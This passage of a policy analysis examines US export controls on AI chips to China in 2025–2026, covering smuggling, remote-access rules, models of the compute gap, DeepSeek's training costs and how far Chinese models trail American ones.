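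Nvidia has responded by cutting off customers. It put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, partly over a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, and the board reinstated him within two weeks. Before he returned, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

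The US government's enforcement looks weak. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

### Licensed sales in 2026

Orders for the H200 were still held up by regulatory uncertainty in April 2026, according to ChinaTalk, three months after BIS relaxed its licensing policy. The first deliveries came in the summer, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, in the quarter it reported in November. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said shipments had stopped (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

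At the 2025 price of $40,000 to $55,000 per H200, $2.4 billion would buy 44,000 to 60,000 chips. Measured in H100e, that is less than a tenth of what Epoch thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

Beijing banned purchases of the H20 in 2025, but it must have allowed some purchases of the H200, since Chinese companies took delivery and AsiaOne describes the arrangement as a deal that Washington and Beijing negotiated. It is unclear how many more H200s Beijing would have accepted.

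Chinese firms that planned to run models on H200s must now revise their plans, and a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips, according to the industry analyst Ma Jihua (quoted in Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Huang uses the same argument to support selling to China. For now, though, the shortage of memory limits how fast companies can switch to domestic chips.

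### A model of what sales and smuggling do to the gap

Larger sales would have had a much larger effect. The Institute for Progress forecast a 31-fold American lead in new compute for 2026, using a model it published in October 2025. The institute assumed that American firms would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and that 75 percent of these, or 5.17 million, would stay in the United States. China would make 167,000 of its own.

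| Case | China acquires | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| No American chips reach China | 0.167 million | 31× |
| Smugglers divert 4% of American chips | 0.167 + 0.276 million | 11.7× |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output as B30As | 0.167 + 1.13 million | 4.0× |

The 26 percent was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The figures in the table apply only if manufacturers can make extra chips for China. If they can't, every chip sold to China is one fewer for other buyers, and the lead in the last case falls to 3.3. If Chinese firms stockpiled and bought 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output, the lead would be 2.4, or 1.7 with fixed supply. In the end, the government approved the older H200.

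The ratio is very sensitive to smuggling because China makes so few chips. In the model, 4 percent of American output is more than China's entire projected output. The institute based the 4 percent on the CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, which would be 4 percent of American production in 2024 if all of them were H100s, and assumed the same share for 2026. Epoch's later estimate for 2025 supports this assumption, since 480,000 H100e is 3.5 percent of the 13.9 million that American firms made that year.

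But the model's result also depends on the CNAS estimate, which is uncertain. Epoch gives it a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000 chips. Replacing 140,000 in the model with 20,000 gives a lead of 25, while using 800,000 gives a lead of 3.

The production figures are also out of date. The institute's headline lead of 31 times is a best case that assumes no smuggling, and it drops to about 21 times with Epoch's newer estimates for Nvidia and Huawei and the other assumptions unchanged. With 4 percent smuggling, the same update lowers the lead only from 11.7 times to about 10.

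### Renting chips abroad

The institute's model leaves out rented chips, which are the largest category in ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started with projects known to serve Chinese companies, mostly in Southeast Asia, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

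The delay in sending data to and from China seems unlikely to stop Chinese firms from using these chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. During training, most data moves between chips in the same data centre, so a delay of a fraction of a second in sending instructions from Beijing hardly matters. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out.

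Renting was mostly legal because the controls applied to chip exports. A Chinese company needed a licence to receive restricted chips, even at a foreign subsidiary. But if a Malaysian company bought the chips, kept them in Malaysia and sold it computing time over the internet, no chip went to a Chinese company. Epoch describes such arrangements as generally permitted, subject to sanctions lists and limits on what customers do with the compute. BIS has since taken a stricter view of some past deals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls that view "contestable".

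### The rule of November 2026

The government moved to close this route with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release dated 15 November (BIS, 2026).

Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 758 H100s or 200 B300s, fewer than in any large AI cluster. BIS will judge applications case by case.

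Operators also need a licence if they start serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Those that started before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exporters that meet reporting requirements are exempt if the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. The rule also tightens checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips, and formally repeals the January 2025 worldwide caps on compute exports.

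The rule has at least two gaps. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for users or products for shoppers. ByteDance runs some of the largest in the world, and the same chips can also train language models, so inspectors may struggle to tell the two uses apart. The rule applies to exports and later transfers abroad, so it also seems not to reach chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

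Even so, companies reacted at once. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers the customers had already ordered, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans.

On 23 November BIS then added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume that applications should be refused. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)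 notes that BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred.

China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries. It threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

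### Two paths to 2030

How much these chips matter depends on enforcement, and Goujon and Reynolds have modelled two paths. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, so their ratios aren't comparable with the Institute for Progress's, which cover a single year's chips. On the strict path, the US government enforces the rules on smuggling and renting and withdraws the H200 licences. On the "transactional" path, it lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big American cloud companies.

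| US lead | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |
| Transactional approach | 7× | 5× | 3× |

Strict enforcement would double the US lead in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. This is plausible given ChinaTalk's figures, since removing the smuggled and rented chips would cut Chinese compute by about half. But stopping new smuggling is easier than recovering chips already in China.

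How much strict enforcement would widen the US lead by 2030 depends on Chinese chipmakers. It would raise the lead from 5x to 17x if their production stays weak, but only from 3x to 5x if production takes off. Epoch's forecasts, which run to 2028, are closer to the weak-production case.

Huang would object that the columns aren't independent of the rows, because strict controls drive China to build up its own production. If that is right, the fair comparison is between strict enforcement with strong Chinese production and the transactional approach with weak production, and the American lead in 2030 is 5 in both cases. Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two approaches, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep Washington from committing to either.

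## DeepSeek and whether more compute keeps American models ahead

A lead in compute matters only if it produces better models or wider use of them. The best-known evidence that it may not do so is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, and DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $5.6 million.

### What the $5.6 million covers

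DeepSeek's engineers set out the sum in their *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so the training would take 57 days. The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. The total covers only the final training run, not salaries, earlier research or the trial runs in which the engineers compared designs and data. It also seems to leave out the training of a model from DeepSeek's R1 series. The engineers used material from that series to teach V3 to reason, but they list only 5,000 GPU-hours for that whole stage.

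Tech Buzz China estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If that was true of DeepSeek's V3, developing it took at least $28 million of compute, which is still cheap.

V3 took little computing power to train mainly because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a small part of itself at a time. It has 671 billion parameters (adjustable settings) but uses only 37 billion of them for any one word or word fragment. Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion, which is 11 times as many. Llama also took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train (30.84 million) and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

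DeepSeek's numbers fit what was already known about training, though some people doubted them. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model like V3. American labs can use the same design. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses only 5 billion parameters at a time and took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train.

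DeepSeek made R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. This stage can be cheap too. The Chinese lab MiniMax spent about $530,000 on it for its M1 model, using 512 H800s over three weeks.

### Whether the controls failed

One reading is that the controls failed, or even taught Chinese labs to be efficient. The H800 was limited by its slow links to other chips, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips computing while data travelled between them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to share this view. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, he says he expects Chinese labs to keep a cost advantage over American ones, which he says neglect cost-cutting "because they don't have to do it". The translation comes from the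 newsletter The Low Down. Bloomberg's reporters had not verified the transcript, but they wrote in Fortune (2026) that Liang suspended a fundraising round partly out of frustration over the leak, which suggests that much of the transcript is genuine.

The other reading is that V3 hardly tested the controls. It needed less than 1 percent of the roughly 240,000 H800s and A800s that reached China while Nvidia could still sell them there. This fits Heim's point in the RAND commentary that one flagship model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. This reading explains V3 better, though it also means that no single strong Chinese model can prove the controls useless.

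Liang has repeatedly named chips as a problem. In a 2024 interview with the journalist Lily Yu, he said that money had never held DeepSeek back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the investor meeting, but Liang's translated answers are more mixed. Asked about the later stages of training, he says that the gap with American labs is mainly in high-quality labelled data, and that neither money nor chips determine how quickly DeepSeek can close that gap.

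### The chips behind the 2026 models

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Both accounts may be true, because training has several stages. Tech Buzz China calculates that the 16,000 Ascends Huawei reportedly allocated to DeepSeek could run the model for customers and do much of the later training. It found no proof that the chips were used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words.

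According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that bigger Chinese companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

Chinese labs have good reason to save their Nvidia chips for pre-training. Tech Buzz China estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips when serving a model, but eight to ten when training one. Meituan says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, which Tech Buzz China considers technically feasible, but the model is well below the frontier. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the lab behind the Kimi models, still appear to use Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

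### How far Chinese models trail

| Measure | Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks in five fields, published May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months behind |
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 months behind |
| Arena's text ranking, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ahead of an American model released 49 days earlier |
| Hacking tasks, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32.2%, against 76.2% for top American models |
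| Progress Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | reached the level of an American model within 93 days |

The eight-month estimate comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, fits an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, so that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

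V4 did best on familiar tests. It scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest, close to GPT-5.5's 100. But it scored only 44 percent on an unpublished programming test and 46 percent on a largely private test of abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 and 79. CAISI is part of the government that runs the export controls, but it chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results. Its estimate is more trustworthy than the two-month gap implied by the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

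Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). It also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was much weaker at turning software flaws into working attacks. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives the scores. K3's cyber rating is less certain than those of other models because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

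The newest figure, 93 days, comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It measures how long Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match one American model. K3.1 Pro still trails the best American models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) gives a lag of "up to nine months" as a warning about how far Chinese models may fall behind, not as a measurement.

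Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but on CAISI's evidence they didn't. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

### An illustration: what a tenfold deficit means in months

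Suppose that Chinese labs have a tenth of the compute of their American rivals, which is roughly Heim's ratio for the two countries. Suppose also that the compute used for frontier training grows 4.5-fold a year on both sides. Then China reaches today's American level after:

lag = ln(deficit) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln 10 ÷ ln 4.5 = 1.53 years, or about 18 months

The 4.5-fold annual growth rate is equivalent to Egan's doubling time of five and a half months, but that figure dates from 2025. Growth may have slowed since, which would make the same deficit last longer. The computing power of AI chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. Tech Buzz China's rough estimate of K3's training compute is about seven times what V3 needed 19 months earlier, or growth of 3.5-fold a year.

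Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Egan reported, that is like multiplying every lab's compute by 2.8 each year. How much this shortens the lag depends on how quickly new methods reach China:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Methods arrive only after the full lag | Methods arrive at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 18 months | 11 months |
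| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 14 months |

The eight months that CAISI measured are closest to the case where growth is fast and methods spread immediately. The inputs are too rough to explain the remaining three months, but methods do seem to spread quickly.

Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply compute and don't replace it. If both sides adopt the same method, a lab with ten times the chips does still have ten times the effective compute. But when better algorithms make effective compute grow faster, each month of lag corresponds to a larger difference in compute, so the same tenfold advantage amounts to a shorter lead.

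DeepSeek's record weakens Anthropic's other argument, that more compute leads to better algorithms. The lab developed V3's methods with far less compute than its American rivals had, and Liang told investors that exploratory research needs very few chips. Perhaps finding ideas takes little compute but testing them at full scale takes a lot, in which case Anthropic and Liang are both partly right.

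### Distillation and rented chips

American companies and officials think distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, explains much of the short lag. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it lets a lab reuse one expensive query many times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for its report, which appears in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model.

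Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access controls. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. An American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, giving as much credit to engineering, algorithms and data.

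American labs have since made distillation harder, and the results so far suggest that distillation had been helping Chinese labs. Z.AI, another Chinese lab, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date partly because of these safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company released GLM-5.4 instead, a smaller model that it says performs like much larger ones. If Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, the lag should grow noticeably over the next year.

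Distillation might also explain why Chinese models do worse on unfamiliar tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises this possibility for K3's weak hacking results. A distilled model learns the skills its makers asked the stronger model about, and may lack others. This is plausible, but tuning a model to popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern without distillation.

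Losing access to rented chips could also slow Chinese labs. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, but expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to the same article in The Business Times. If each release takes the same amount of computing, doubling the interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute is abroad.

Chinese progress that depends on American models would also slow if American labs slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggling, distillation and other American help. They ask how large the gap would be if the United States paused or slowed its own progress. The current lag doesn't measure that gap, which is the relevant one for anyone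 who wants to use the lead for safety work.

### Whether one well-supplied lab is enough

CSIS argues against comparing national totals, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match American training runs. CSIS used xAI's 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis as the benchmark, and thought that China could follow as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how hard that is with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at 81,000 H100e, 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch projects 141,000 H100e for early 2028, still only 12 percent of what Colossus 2 has now. To match Colossus 2, China would need to gather about 1.2 million H100e. By ChinaTalk's estimate, that is two fifths of all the compute Chinese firms can use. Many of those firms'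 chips are abroad or busy serving customers, and chips from different makers don't work well together in one training run.

But a lab doesn't need a cluster the size of Colossus 2 to train a strong model. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model of K3's size in about 49 days. Horinger has the equivalent of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each of which trains at about the same speed as a 950DT. If all its chips worked as one cluster, it could pre-train such a model in under a month.

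So CSIS is right about a single run at K3's scale. But the lab would still need compute for all the experiments that precede the run, and CSIS itself expects the strategy to fail once a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. China also isn't concentrating its chips much today. Liang complained to investors that too many Chinese companies build the same kind of model and spread resources thin, while perhaps three do in the United States.

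### Cheap models and wide use

A rival view is that wide use matters more than having the best model. Chinese labs often let anyone download and run their models, and these "open-weight" models tend to be cheap. CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thinks the spread of Chinese open models could move the centre of AI development to China. Liang apparently sees China as the world's low-cost supplier of AI, much as it became for manufactured goods. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could outweigh lower model quality, though it says businesses still use Chinese open models less than the leading closed ones.

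Heim replies that serving users takes compute too, so the country with more of it can run more AI "workers". The need for compute to serve users doesn't constrain DeepSeek much yet. Tech Buzz China estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could handle its current paid demand, and those chips would provide about 0.3 percent of the compute available to Chinese firms. The constraint would grow if millions of businesses used AI agents all day.

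Open weights partly avoid the limit, because whoever downloads the model supplies the chips. CAISI, for example, ran V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s. But DeepSeek earns nothing when companies run its models on their own machines, so wide adoption does little to pay for the next model. Anthropic says that Chinese labs now seem to be withholding the weights of their best models. That would bring in more revenue, but the labs would need enough chips to serve every customer themselves.
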